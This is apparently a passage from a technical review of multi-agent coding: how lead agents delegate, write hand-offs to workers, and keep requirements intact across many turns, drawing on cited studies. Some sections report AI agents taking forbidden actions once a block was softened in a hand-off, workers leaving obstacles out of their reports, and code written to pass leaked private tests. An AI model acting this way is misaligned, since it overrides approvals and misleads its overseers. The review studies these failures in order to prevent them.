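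This evidence is thin because Samway and colleagues ran each setup only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 tasks. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it suggests using workers wherever the job has the most independent work left. For a trading bot with a vague brief, that might be finding out how the exchange handles partial orders and rejected payments, but if the bot has a complete design and tests for every module, it is more likely to be writing the modules.

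### Easy tasks or hard ones

Samway and colleagues found the largest gains on easy tasks, while Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol on ProgramBench, but much else differed:

| | Samway and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | Medium | Extra high |
| Harness | Their own, with one command-line tool | Codex |
| Prompt to the lead | Assign work to a team, in most setups at named stages | Delegate "when useful" |
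| Limit on workers | 5 | 20 at once |
| Single agent's average run | About 2 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Single agent's average score | 52% to 58% | 76% |
| Tasks | 200, three runs each | 30, two runs each |

The reasoning setting is a plausible cause, because workers can add the simple features that an agent misses when it stops early. An agent that works for 39 minutes may finish nearly all of an easy program, which would leave room for improvement only on hard ones.

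The prompts could matter too, since a lead told to use a team will do so even on a small job. But GPT-5.6 Sol also delegated on every task in Lyu and colleagues' runs, where it could choose whether to delegate. The kind of work delegated may matter more. When Samway and colleagues delegated only implementation, their own pattern reversed, and the teams generally did worst on easy tasks.

The harness and the limit on workers are harder to judge. Five workers may cover too little of a large program to change its score. Codex cannot be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues also saw larger gains on hard tasks with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. Nobody has yet varied these settings one at a time, so the disagreement is unresolved.

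### Who controls the sequence

In most of these experiments, the model decides when to delegate, what to do next and when to stop. *LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that an ordinary program should make those decisions whenever the steps are known in advance. The program would call the model only for work that needs judgement, such as writing a function or summarising a document.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a job that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model controlling the sequence may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a loop in a program runs exactly eight times. Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a model makes the right choice 99% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one, it will correctly complete a job of 50 choices in only about 60% of runs, since 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605. Qi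 and colleagues point out that a better model lowers the error rate but still offers no guarantee.

The main reply is that developers often don't know the steps in advance. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) summarises guidance that Anthropic published in 2024, which recommends a predefined workflow when the subtasks are known and letting a model direct the work when they depend on what the agent finds. Debugging is a typical example of the second situation, because each discovery changes where to look next.

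Qi and colleagues accept this for fully exploratory work. For cases in between, they propose that the program query the model for the next stage and then run that stage, within a fixed limit on steps. This guarantees that the loop will end and that required checks will run, but the model may still pick the wrong stage or write incorrect code within it.

Qi and colleagues tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, not agents that build programs. On three categories of the OSWorld benchmark, their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps. When the same model controlled the sequence itself, it completed 72.1% with up to 100 steps. The second figure comes from a public leaderboard rather than a matched comparison, so other differences between the two agents could explain part of the gain.

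Samway and colleagues' results on waiting give some support to each side. With the short prompt, a harness that made the lead wait scored about 6 points higher than one that let the lead choose. When clearly told to collect every report, the lead did equally well whether or not the harness made it wait.

The harness can also leave the model in charge but store its plan and show it again at every turn. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with single agents on 500 real bug reports in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. For the weakest of their four models, a stored plan raised the success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%, mainly because the agent stopped giving up before it had edited anything. For the two strongest, it barely changed the success rate but cut costs by about 30%. Most of that saving came from the agents running fewer checks after an edit, which may not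 be worth the risk in software that handles money.

For financial software, it makes sense for the harness to enforce the steps that must never be skipped. A fixed program can block changes to the order code from being merged until a set of tests has passed, whatever the lead decides. The lead can still choose how to investigate a fault or which module to improve next.

### Keeping edits apart

Agents that share a workspace can overwrite one another's work. To prevent this, Samway and colleagues used a prompt that told the lead to name, in each implementation assignment, the files the worker owned, the files it must not touch, the interfaces it had to preserve and the tests to run. The lead kept ownership of the shared interfaces and the code that joined the parts. In the fixed-size teams, only 0.1% of the files that implementation workers wrote had more than one author.

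File ownership did not cover everything in the workspace. When a worker built its program, the build overwrote the reference program, which had the same file name. Workers' most common question to the lead was where to find the original. Ownership also does not ensure that the parts fit together. In the Lua rebuild, no agent was assigned to connect the libraries to the core.

The alternative is to give each agent its own copy of the repository and combine the changes later. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes the largest published example. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They wrote it from scratch over two weeks in early 2026, for just under $20,000.

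There was no lead agent. A simple program restarted each agent whenever it finished a session, and the agents chose their own tasks. Each session went as follows:

1. The agent claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared list, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git made the second choose another.
2. It worked on the task in its own copy of the repository, inside an isolated container.
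3. It fetched the other agents' changes, merged them with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and removed its claim.
4. The program started a new session with a fresh context.

Agents claimed tasks, not files, so two agents could still change the same lines. Git cannot combine such changes automatically and reports a merge conflict. Carlini says conflicts were frequent and the agents resolved them, but gives no figures on how often they resolved them correctly. UT Austin teaches a variant in which an agent claims a task by creating a folder and works in a git worktree, a separate working folder linked to the same repository.

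This arrangement worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this by dividing the test instead of the code. GCC, an established compiler, compiled a randomly chosen majority of the Linux files, and the new compiler compiled the rest. If the result failed to run, the fault was in the new compiler's share of the files, and the agent could narrow it down further. Each agent could then work on a different bug. A bank replacing an old interest calculator could do something similar by running a few account types through the new code and the rest through the old program.

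The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines and could build a working version of Linux for three processor families. It relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisation turned off. Carlini did not give a single agent the same budget, so the project shows that 16 agents can build a program of this size, but not that using 16 was the cheapest way to do it.

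Near the end, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added an automatic system that tested each change and blocked any that broke working code, but regressions still limited progress. These tests need to run on the combined code, because two changes can each pass every test in separate copies of the code and still fail once merged.

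## Writing instructions that keep the requirements intact

After dividing the work, the lead has to write a message for each worker. Anthropic advises including any file paths, error messages and decisions the worker needs. Suppose a shop must never charge a customer twice for the same order. That requirement can get lost in four ways:

- The lead never learns of it, because it doesn't ask what should happen when the same request arrives twice.
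- The lead knows the rule but leaves it out of the worker's instructions.
- The lead gives the rule to the worker who reviews the code but not to the one who writes it.
- The lead turns the rule into advice, such as "try to avoid duplicate charges".

### Requirements the lead never obtains

In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models had to build business tools from vague requests. The seven tasks included checking supplier invoices and reviewing documents for policy violations. Another language model played the client, who knew the full requirements but gave details only when asked.

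The best model, Claude Opus 5, obtained 65% of the requirements, while human participants obtained 83%. The humans went back to the client throughout the job, typically for more than 20 exchanges, while the models usually asked their questions before building the tool.

In a further test with two models, Srivastava and colleagues supplied the full specification at the start. The benchmark score, which uses the worst result from three builds on each test, rose by 7 to 20 points in all four comparisons. They did not check whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds.

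An agent that lacks a detail may also stop without asking for it. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions for operating software systems, and those that stopped either asked a question or simply left the task undone. A missing target, such as which branch to change, was the easiest gap to ask about because the agent could see the candidates. One model asked roughly three times as often in the Codex harness as in the OpenCode harness, possibly because Codex gives it a specific tool for asking.

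A missing rule about repeated charges is probably harder to notice than a missing branch name, because nothing in the workspace shows that there is a choice to make.

### Known details that never reach the worker

Srivastava and colleagues built a harness in which the lead talked to the client and a separate worker wrote the code. To measure what got lost between the two, they checked field names, the exact labels under which programs exchange data. A field name is easy to check because it either appears in the code or doesn't. For example, according to the lead's standing prompt, attached documents arrive in a field called `file_data`.

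When a build got the required fields wrong, they compared what the lead knew with what it had told the worker, and sorted the failure into one of three categories:

- **Elicitation gap:** the lead never obtained the field name.
- **Hand-off loss:** the lead had the name, but none of its messages to the worker contained it.
- **Implementation error:** the worker received the name and still got it wrong.

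If the lead passed on the name only after the worker had written the code, the failure counted as an implementation error, so the count of hand-off losses is a minimum.

Of 292 builds, 29 (about 10%) had a hand-off loss. All 29 involved the attachment field, which only three of the seven tasks used, and 24 occurred in the 42 builds of the compliance-review tool. On that task, builds with a hand-off loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. Weaker models lost the field's name more often, which probably explains part of that difference. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds, while Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never did. Another 25 builds returned the wrong response fields, 19 because of elicitation gaps and 6 because of implementation errors.

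In one compliance build, the lead told the worker, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The worker guessed three field names, `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished tool never read the contract it was supposed to review.

The lead's standing prompt included the instruction "Include relevant context" but no instruction to copy field names exactly. In Claude Code and Codex, the agent could read the same names from a file, and all three models tested there read attachments. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their own worker that file.

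Files can carry other background too. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project to write computer-checked proofs, the lead can attach an earlier worker's research notes or a list of statements known to be false, so the next worker doesn't have to repeat the search.

### Details that reach the wrong worker

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what each member of a team needs to know. Each of its 110 scenarios describes two to six roles and supplies 7 to 13 pieces of information, one of which is irrelevant to every role. The model is told to give each role only what it needs. In one version of the test, the model lists the pieces for each role, and in the other it writes each role's instructions.

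To pass a scenario, the model must give each role everything that role needs and nothing else. The 33 models passed 17.2% of scenarios on average across the two versions. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 35.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 13.9%.

These pass rates understate the quality of the instructions, because one mistake in a team's instructions fails the whole scenario. When writing instructions, Opus 4.8 passed only 10% of scenarios, but it included 94% of the required pieces, and 93% of the pieces it included were in the right place.

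Sun, Ren and colleagues analysed the mistakes of 27 of the models in more detail. The models left out shared background for 12% to 39% of the working agents and 17% to 45% of the reviewers, depending on the type of team. In one type of team, two agents worked on `PLAN.md` and two others on `SOLUTION.md`. In about a quarter of cases, the models sent instructions about one file to agents responsible for the other.

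Extra information can also do harm. If the lead gives a programmer the reviewer's private tests, the programmer can write code that passes those tests without solving the general problem.

The benchmark scores only the instructions, so it doesn't show how often these mistakes lead to a faulty program. Only 10 of the scenarios involve software, and the scoring program can count a good paraphrase as an omission.

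More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 passed 63% of a 30-scenario subset at medium reasoning effort and 53% at both low and high effort. Three weaker models did no better when told to list each role's needs before writing. Shared background is safer in the project's instruction files, which most Claude Code workers receive automatically.

### Rules that turn into advice

A requirement can reach the right worker but no longer come across as mandatory. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented business requests rather than code. In each case, a model acting as reviewer correctly found an unmet condition that blocked the request. A second model call wrote the hand-off, and a third, the executor, chose an action from a fixed list using the hand-off but not the full policy.

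In one example, the reviewer found that nobody had given security approval for a summary meant for an outside company. The hand-off described the approval as a formality that should not cause a missed deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

The main experiment covered 1,296 cases and six model configurations. In the control cases, every hand-off passed the block on unchanged, and the executor never chose a forbidden action. The other cases used five kinds of rewriting. For kinds tested in several versions, the table shows the most damaging version.

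| Change in the hand-off | Block weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: repeated summarising shortens the text | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral: a later agent is left to deal with the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Convergence: repeated remarks make the risk seem low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: the block becomes a detail of an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
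| Precedent substitution: a similar past approval replaces the missing one | 38.3% | 24.2% |

A fixed format limited the damage. When the compressed hand-off kept its fixed fields, it lost or weakened the block in 27.8% of cases, and the executor never chose a forbidden action.

Sun, Wang and colleagues designed these conditions to produce each kind of change, so the rates do not measure how often such changes happen in ordinary work. They also told the executor that the hand-off was authoritative and that caveats alone were no reason to stop, which probably raised the share of forbidden actions.

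They then repaired 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, by restoring four facts: the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The rate was 7.0% when they left out the explicit stop, but still zero when they left out any one of the other facts. In a separate comparison, adding only the missing condition reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the explicit stop eliminated them. "Security approval is missing" is therefore much less effective than "Do not send this. Security approval is missing."

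Telling the executor to check for authorisation also worked, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But this didn't repair the hand-off, so another agent that relied on it without the same check could still take a forbidden action.

### Notes for a worker who takes over

A worker that continues unfinished code needs to know what the previous one tried. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 real bug-fixing tasks. They then gave the code and the original task to a successor, either alone or with one of three records of the earlier work:

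- the full log of commands, results and edits
- a summary in ordinary prose
- a structured note with set fields

The harness used its own records to fill in some fields of the structured note, including the changed files, the last test command and its result. A model wrote the rest, such as what it had understood, what remained uncertain and what to do next.

The successors were the small open models Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Devstral Small 2. The table gives their results in that order. Steps are the median number of recorded actions and tool results.

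| Record given to the successor | Median opening prompt | Bugs fixed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,200 characters | 46.4%, 42.5%, 34.3% | 99, 49, 175 |
| Full log | 87,000 characters | 52.5%, 49.2%, 49.2% | 41, 21, 73 |
| Summary | 9,800 characters | 51.4%, 44.2%, 43.6% | 53, 33, 123 |
| Structured note | 10,000 characters | 50.8%, 43.6%, 44.8% | 55, 39, 125 |

Every kind of record saved work, because without one the successor had to reread files and rerun tests to find out what had happened. The full log helped all three models fix more bugs, but the gains from summaries and structured notes were statistically clear only for Devstral. When the bug was still unfixed at the hand-off, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none.

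KC and Budathoki found weaknesses in both short notes and full logs. A short note may leave out the exact test command or a warning that matters for the next edit. On one bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, only the successor with the full log succeeded. But a full log can make the useful evidence hard to find among failed attempts, and on a longer job it becomes impractically large.

Structured notes work best when the important facts fit their fields. In another Sphinx bug, the structured note recorded the fault, the relevant test and the doubts about a partial fix, and only the successor that received it succeeded. In a bug in pytest, a testing tool, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed. The successor that received it failed, while those that received the summary or the full log succeeded.

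Any record can also mislead a successor that trusts it too much, as the resumed agent's notes did in Lyu and colleagues' runs on delta. KC and Budathoki therefore told successors to treat the record as historical evidence and check it against the code. A sensible compromise is to give the successor a structured note and keep the full log in a file, where the successor can look up missing details.

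### Failures that workers do not report

Information can also get lost on the way back to the lead. Besides making false statements in its work report, a worker may fail to mention an obstacle.

The best measurement comes from web searches for facts, not from code. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with lead agents that sent questions to workers. When a website refused access, single agents answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, while leads with workers answered 52% to 54% correctly. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, but a lead learns of it only if the worker mentions it. In one case, the lead kept sending workers to the same blocked site.

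Asking workers to report inaccessible pages gave mixed results. On questions about economic growth, it raised GPT-5's accuracy from 43% to 51% when delegation was optional and from 35% to 44% when it was required. It lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 8 and 9 points in those two settings. A lead should still ask workers to report failures, but the harness can pass on error messages and failed tests more reliably.

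### An instruction for charging a customer

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that every instruction state the exact question, the sources and actions allowed, the form of the answer, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. CodeDelegator's three-part specification covers the goal, inputs and outputs but has no separate part for when to stop.

A poor instruction for a payment function might read: "Write a function that charges a customer for an order. Handle errors and try to avoid duplicate charges. We aren't live yet, so be careful with the real payment system."

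The worker has to guess almost everything that matters. It might send a price in pence, 1999, to a system that expects pounds, and charge £1,999 instead of £19.99. If the payment company doesn't respond, the worker's code might submit the charge again, even though the first one went through. The instruction to "be careful" also doesn't forbid a live charge.

The table gives a better version, with invented file and field names, and the measured failure that each line addresses.

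| Subject | Instruction to the worker | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Write `charge_customer` in `billing/charge.py` and its tests in `tests/test_charge.py`. Change no other files. Read `docs/payment_api.md` first. | Models gave instructions about one file to agents responsible for another. |
| Currency unit | `amount_minor` is a whole number of the currency's smallest unit. In GBP, 1999 means £19.99. In JPY, it means ¥1,999. Reject decimals, zero and negative numbers. | The best model obtained only 65% of the client's requirements. |
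| Field names | Accept `payment_id`, `customer_id`, `amount_minor` and `currency`. Return `status`, `charge_id` and `reason`. `status` must be `paid`, `declined` or `unknown`. Use these names exactly. | In 29 of 292 builds, the lead knew a field name but never passed it on. |
| Repeated request | Save the request in the `payments` table before contacting the payment company. The table accepts each `payment_id` once. If the same request arrives again, return the saved result, or `unknown` if there is none, and send nothing. If any detail differs, raise `PaymentConflict`. If the company doesn't answer, return `unknown` and do not retry. | Leads missed requirements, and rewriting turned firm rules into advice. |
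| Forbidden action | Do not call the live payment system. Finance has not approved live charges, and only finance can approve them. Use the test system. | Executors chose forbidden actions when the hand-off lacked an explicit stop. |
| Tests | Run `pytest tests/test_charge.py`. Cover both currencies, a declined card, no answer, a repeated request and a changed amount. Two simultaneous requests with one `payment_id` must send only one charge. | Short notes left out the exact test command. |
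| When to ask | If `payment_api.md` contradicts this message or leaves a case open, stop and return a question with the possible answers. | Agents stopped without asking for the missing detail. |
| Report | Return the test output, every error and anything you did not test. | Workers' failures did not reach the lead. |

The rule for a missing answer is strict because the payment company may have taken the money before the connection failed. A separate process has to look up the real result later. Each new attempt, such as one with a different card, needs a new `payment_id`.

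The line about live charges contains all four facts from the repair experiment. It belongs in the message because a worker might plausibly use the live system while testing. Sun, Ren and colleagues count it as a mistake to forbid something the worker would never have considered, but they did not measure whether doing so causes harm. If the reviewer has private tests, the lead should leave them out of this message.

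These studies measured the failures separately, and none involved payment code. They give a reason for each line of the instruction but do not show how much the whole instruction would improve the result.

### What longer instructions cost

The better instruction is roughly 500 tokens long. The worker's model processes it again each time it is called, so longer jobs use more tokens on it, but the share stays small. In *Handoff Debt*, the Qwen successor with a structured note took a median of 55 steps and processed 660,000 tokens in total. If about half of those steps were model calls, a 500-token instruction would account for about 14,000 tokens, or 2% of the total.

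A longer opening prompt can also reduce total token use. Summaries and structured notes added about 2,700 characters to the prompt but reduced the total tokens processed by 42% to 63%. Even the full log, which added about 80,000 characters, cut the total by at least half. These figures exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

Irrelevant text is a bigger problem than length. When Sun, Ren and colleagues added irrelevant information to their scenarios, six models made more mistakes assigning information to roles. With three irrelevant pieces added, the models misplaced an average of 1.2 pieces per scenario. The lead should therefore include every rule that affects the worker's code and leave out background that the worker can look up in a named file.

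## Adding and correcting requirements over many turns

A lead can give the worker one complete specification or build the program through a series of instructions. In a series, the worker edits code that already works, and every edit can break it. Suppose the first instruction for a trading bot limits its spending to £10,000 a day. Three turns later, the lead asks the worker to make the bot handle partial fills, in which the exchange completes only part of an order. The worker adds this feature correctly but leaves partial fills out of the daily total, so the bot can now spend more than £10,000 a day. Programmers call it a regression when a change breaks something that used to work.

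### What has to hold at every turn

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, state this condition exactly. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, divides each job into stages. Let A<sub>i</sub> be the requirements that stage i adds, and Q<sub>i</sub> all the requirements so far:

Q<sub>1</sub> = A<sub>1</sub>, Q<sub>i+1</sub> = Q<sub>i</sub> ∪ A<sub>i+1</sub>

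For a workspace W, Z<sub>g</sub>(W) is 1 if the program passes the tests for requirement g, and 0 if it doesn't. Similarly, b(W) is 1 if the software's original features still pass their own tests. The program is correct at stage i if

C<sub>i</sub>(W) = b(W) × ∏<sub>g∈Q<sub>i</sub></sub> Z<sub>g</sub>(W) = 1

Every factor is 0 or 1, so one failure anywhere makes the whole product 0.

One task extends Excalidraw, an online diagram editor, in six stages:

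1. Add a "Grow" menu to a selected shape.
2. Let the menu create a second shape, joined to the first by an arrow.
3. Make the arrow follow when someone drags either shape.
4. Convert a shape to another type without losing its text, style or arrows.
5. Add blur effects that also appear in exported images.
6. Let one shape clip the content above it to its own outline.

The sixth request builds directly on only the second and fifth, but the final program must still reroute arrows and convert shapes, and it must leave hand-drawn arrows unchanged.

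A follow-up message can add a requirement or correct unfinished work. For example, asking for arrows to follow a shape when it is dragged adds a requirement. If the agent has already received that request, telling it that an arrow stayed behind is a correction.

### Three ways to delegate the same job

FeatureLoop has 61 tasks from 34 open-source projects. Each task has two to eight stages, and just over half have two. Feng and colleagues ran 12 models on every task in Claude Code, delegating the work in three ways. A task counted as complete only if the final program met the condition above for the last stage.

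| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| The full specification at the start, for one session | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| One stage at a time, with one response to each | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| One stage at a time, with up to two corrections per stage | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 59.0%, 68.9% and 72.1%.

The agent did better when it learned the requirements in stages than when it had the full specification from the start, even though the final requirements and tests were the same. One likely reason is that each new request made the agent start working again. Staged runs used 75% more tokens, and Lyu and colleagues found on ProgramBench that single agents often stop too early.

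Extra work probably doesn't fully explain why agents did better in staged runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 9.8 points more tasks but used more than five times as many tokens, while Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, made the same gain with only 19% more tokens. Smaller steps may help on their own, especially since the benchmark put them in a sensible order and left out anything that already worked. Feng and colleagues did not allow the same number of responses to the agent that had the full specification, so their results cannot separate these causes.

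A lead that has the full specification could therefore share it as background and ask for one stage at a time. This would alert the worker to later requirements that affect the design, although none of these studies tested this approach.

### Corrections that fail and features that break

Agents were fairly good at adding requirements. When a request contained information they could not have had earlier, they implemented it at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. They were much worse at repairing failed stages. Of 733 failed stages, 95 passed after one correction. A second correction repaired another 18, fewer than 3% of those still failing, which brought the total repaired to 15.4%.

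The 15.4% figure partly reflects how the benchmark counts failures. Each stage includes all earlier requirements, so one unrepaired fault can make every later stage fail. Nine TypeScript tasks accounted for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents repaired only 14 of those 354. They repaired 26% of the failed stages on the other tasks. Each correction described at most two problems, so it may have left out others.

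Repairs were often incomplete. When an agent fixed one requirement, another was still failing in 20.9% of cases. Feng and colleagues also retested 642 requirements that had passed, and 73 of them (11.4%) failed at later stages.

Models that were better at repairing failures were not necessarily better at preserving what already worked. Grok 4.6 repaired 24.7% of its failed stages, the highest share of any model, but kept only 71.7% of its working requirements. GPT-6 Astra repaired 12.1% and kept all 57 of the requirements tested. A worker that responds well to corrections may still need close checking for regressions.

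In one of Grok's runs, on the chat application NextChat, the agent repaired the first stage after a correction, then introduced a runtime error while working on the second. The error remained through the last four stages, while the agent added profiles, launch options, a status display and themes. The final program met one requirement in six. In 140 of the 263 failed runs with corrections, the agent carried a known problem forward.

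### Instructions that replace earlier ones

In FeatureLoop, the list of requirements only grows. In real projects, people also change their minds, and the worker then has to remove behaviour that used to be correct. *EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such changes in 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. After every round, tests check all the requirements still in force.

Shen and colleagues tested 13 agents in two ways. In the persistent test, each agent built on its own code and had four attempts. An attempt ended at its first failed round, and all later rounds counted as failures. A round counted as passed if any of the four attempts passed it. In the single-round test, each agent had one attempt at each round, starting from correct code for all the earlier rounds.

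| Model | Single rounds passed | Persistent score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 44.0% |

The model with the best single-round score came third when it had to build on its own earlier code. Across all the agents, the share still passing in the persistent test fell from 46.7% in round one to 26.9% in round three and 21.3% in round five. Because of the stopping rule, this share can only fall within a task. But agents starting from correct code passed 52% to 57% from round three to round eight, so the later requests were not simply harder.

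Pass rates also varied with the type of change. In early rounds, agents passed 43.2% of the rounds that extended the program, 31.9% of those that corrected earlier behaviour and 25.0% of those that conflicted with an earlier requirement. In 87% to 90% of failed rounds, the main problem was that the agent missed a requirement still in force.

A lead should therefore keep one current list of requirements and say explicitly what each change cancels. For example, "Limit spending to £5,000 per stock" leaves it unclear whether the old daily limit still applies, so it is better to write "Keep the £10,000 daily limit and add a limit of £5,000 per stock."

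### How the code itself gets worse

Passing tests can hide a gradual decline in the code's structure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline on 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, each of which extends the agent's earlier program. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files and later adds other programming languages. An agent that writes the rules for Python directly into the search code has to rework that code when the next language is added.

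Their main measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Cyclomatic complexity, CC, counts the independent paths through a function, so each added decision raises it. Orlanski and colleagues combine it with the number of lines of code, SLOC, to give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. For example, if a program has one function with 100 lines and a CC of 16, and two functions that each have 25 lines and a CC of 4, their masses are 160, 20 and 20, so erosion is 160/200, or 80%.

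Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. On one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. In 473 Python projects written mainly by people, erosion rose in 53% and averaged 0.34, half the agents' 0.68. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5% of the agents' runs.

Asking for cleaner code helped at the start but usually did not stop the decline. With GPT-5.5, a prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also reduced the share of checkpoints where the program passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%.

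The 14.8% was the best result of any model, so most of these programs had faults as well as poor structure. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of core features at 66.8% of checkpoints, but those tests alone would not have revealed the erosion. Orlanski and colleagues do not show that erosion caused later failures. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the first to the last, but later checkpoints also involve larger programs.

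At each checkpoint, the agent started with an empty conversation and received only the new specification and its existing code, so long conversations cannot explain the decline.

### When a simulated user gives the instructions

The tests above use a fixed order of requests. In three other benchmarks, a language model simulates the user and chooses the next request based on each response. This is closer to how a lead directs a worker.

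*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) adapted 75 tasks from benchmarks that normally supply the full specification. Its simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's files and reveals the requirements a few at a time. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with the full specification but 26.7% with the simulated user, at more than twice the cost. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

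In FeatureLoop, by contrast, staged requests helped. The timing of the details may explain the difference. In SWE-Interact, the user often gave exact function names and settings only after the agent had written its own version, so the agent had to rework it. FeatureLoop's requests more often described a distinct piece of behaviour. SWE-Interact's user also could not run the program. About 12% of the failure labels covered requirements that the user never mentioned, while forgotten requirements and technical bugs each accounted for about a third of the labels.

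For a lead, this suggests sending features in stages but giving the exact interface for each feature before the worker starts on it.

In *UserSWE*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 72 bug-fixing tasks and ran the tests after every turn. Their simulated user describes the problem clearly or vaguely, and may suggest a right or wrong cause. For instance, when exported dates are a day early because the program converts the time zone twice, the user might insist that the time zone is fine and blame the template. Wu and colleagues based the mix of styles on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Only 19% of the sessions that changed code opened with both a clear description and a correct idea of the cause.

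| Model | Solved in 1 turn | Within 2 turns | Within 5 turns | Within 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

The model with the best single-turn score finished last of the three, so that score is a poor guide for choosing a worker that will receive many corrections. The last three turns added little, partly because only the 22 tasks with two linked bugs allowed more than five turns.

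Wu and colleagues also tested four of the models with a user who was always clear and correct. Three of the four scored 0.02 to 0.08 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards solving a task in fewer turns. Kimi K3 scored slightly lower.

*SWE-DIVE* (Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu, 2026) provides much more limited evidence. It tested three kinds of simulated user on 11 tasks with a small model, and the success rates were similar. In one task, a user who gave precise corrections noticed code in the wrong file and an unrelated leftover change, and the agent fixed the bug within four turns. When the user made vague requests instead, the agent rewrote much more of the code and fixed the bug, but broke 10 tests that had passed before.

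All three simulated users have reliable information about what the code should do, which a lead may lack. SWE-Interact's user has the complete requirements, and SWE-DIVE's also has the reference solution. UserSWE's user can be wrong about a cause, but its facts come from the bug report and the real fix, and it sees the results of the correct tests. A lead has only what it has learned from the person, which is often incomplete, as in *AppSci-Bench*. It may therefore confidently "correct" code that was already right.

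### How errors add up

Small error rates add up over turns just as they do over the choices in a long job. If each turn independently has a 95% chance of leaving the program sound, the chance that all ten do is

0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60

To have a 95% chance over ten turns, each turn would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Real turns are not independent. An early error makes later failures more likely, as in the NextChat run, where one fault spoiled five stages. But a project that has succeeded for several turns is probably easier than average or has a better agent, so its next turn is more likely to succeed.

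Shen and colleagues' results show the second effect. In their persistent test, 46.7% passed the first round. If each round had been independent with that same pass rate, only 2.2% would have passed all five, but 21.3% did. Among those that had passed every earlier round, the average pass rate per round rose from about 76% between rounds one and three to about 89% between rounds three and five.

The lead can also change the odds by noticing a failure and acting on it. The table keeps the simple 95% assumption and supposes the lead detects every failed turn.

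| What the lead does after a failed turn | Chance that the turn ends sound | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 60% |
| Sends up to two corrections, which work 15.4% of the time | 95.8% | 65% |
| Restores the last sound version and tries again, which works half the time | 97.5% | 78% |
| Restores the last sound version and tries again, which works 95% of the time | 99.75% | 98% |

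The repair rate in the second row comes from FeatureLoop, but no study has measured the retry rates in the last two rows. A 95% success rate for retries is probably too optimistic, because a request that has failed once is likely to be hard. Still, separate attempts at the same task often end differently. Shen and colleagues made four attempts at each task, and when at least one attempt passed round five, all four did only 20% of the time.

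### Continue, correct, restart or go back

After each response, the lead should run the tests for every requirement still in force, including those from the first turn. It then has four options.

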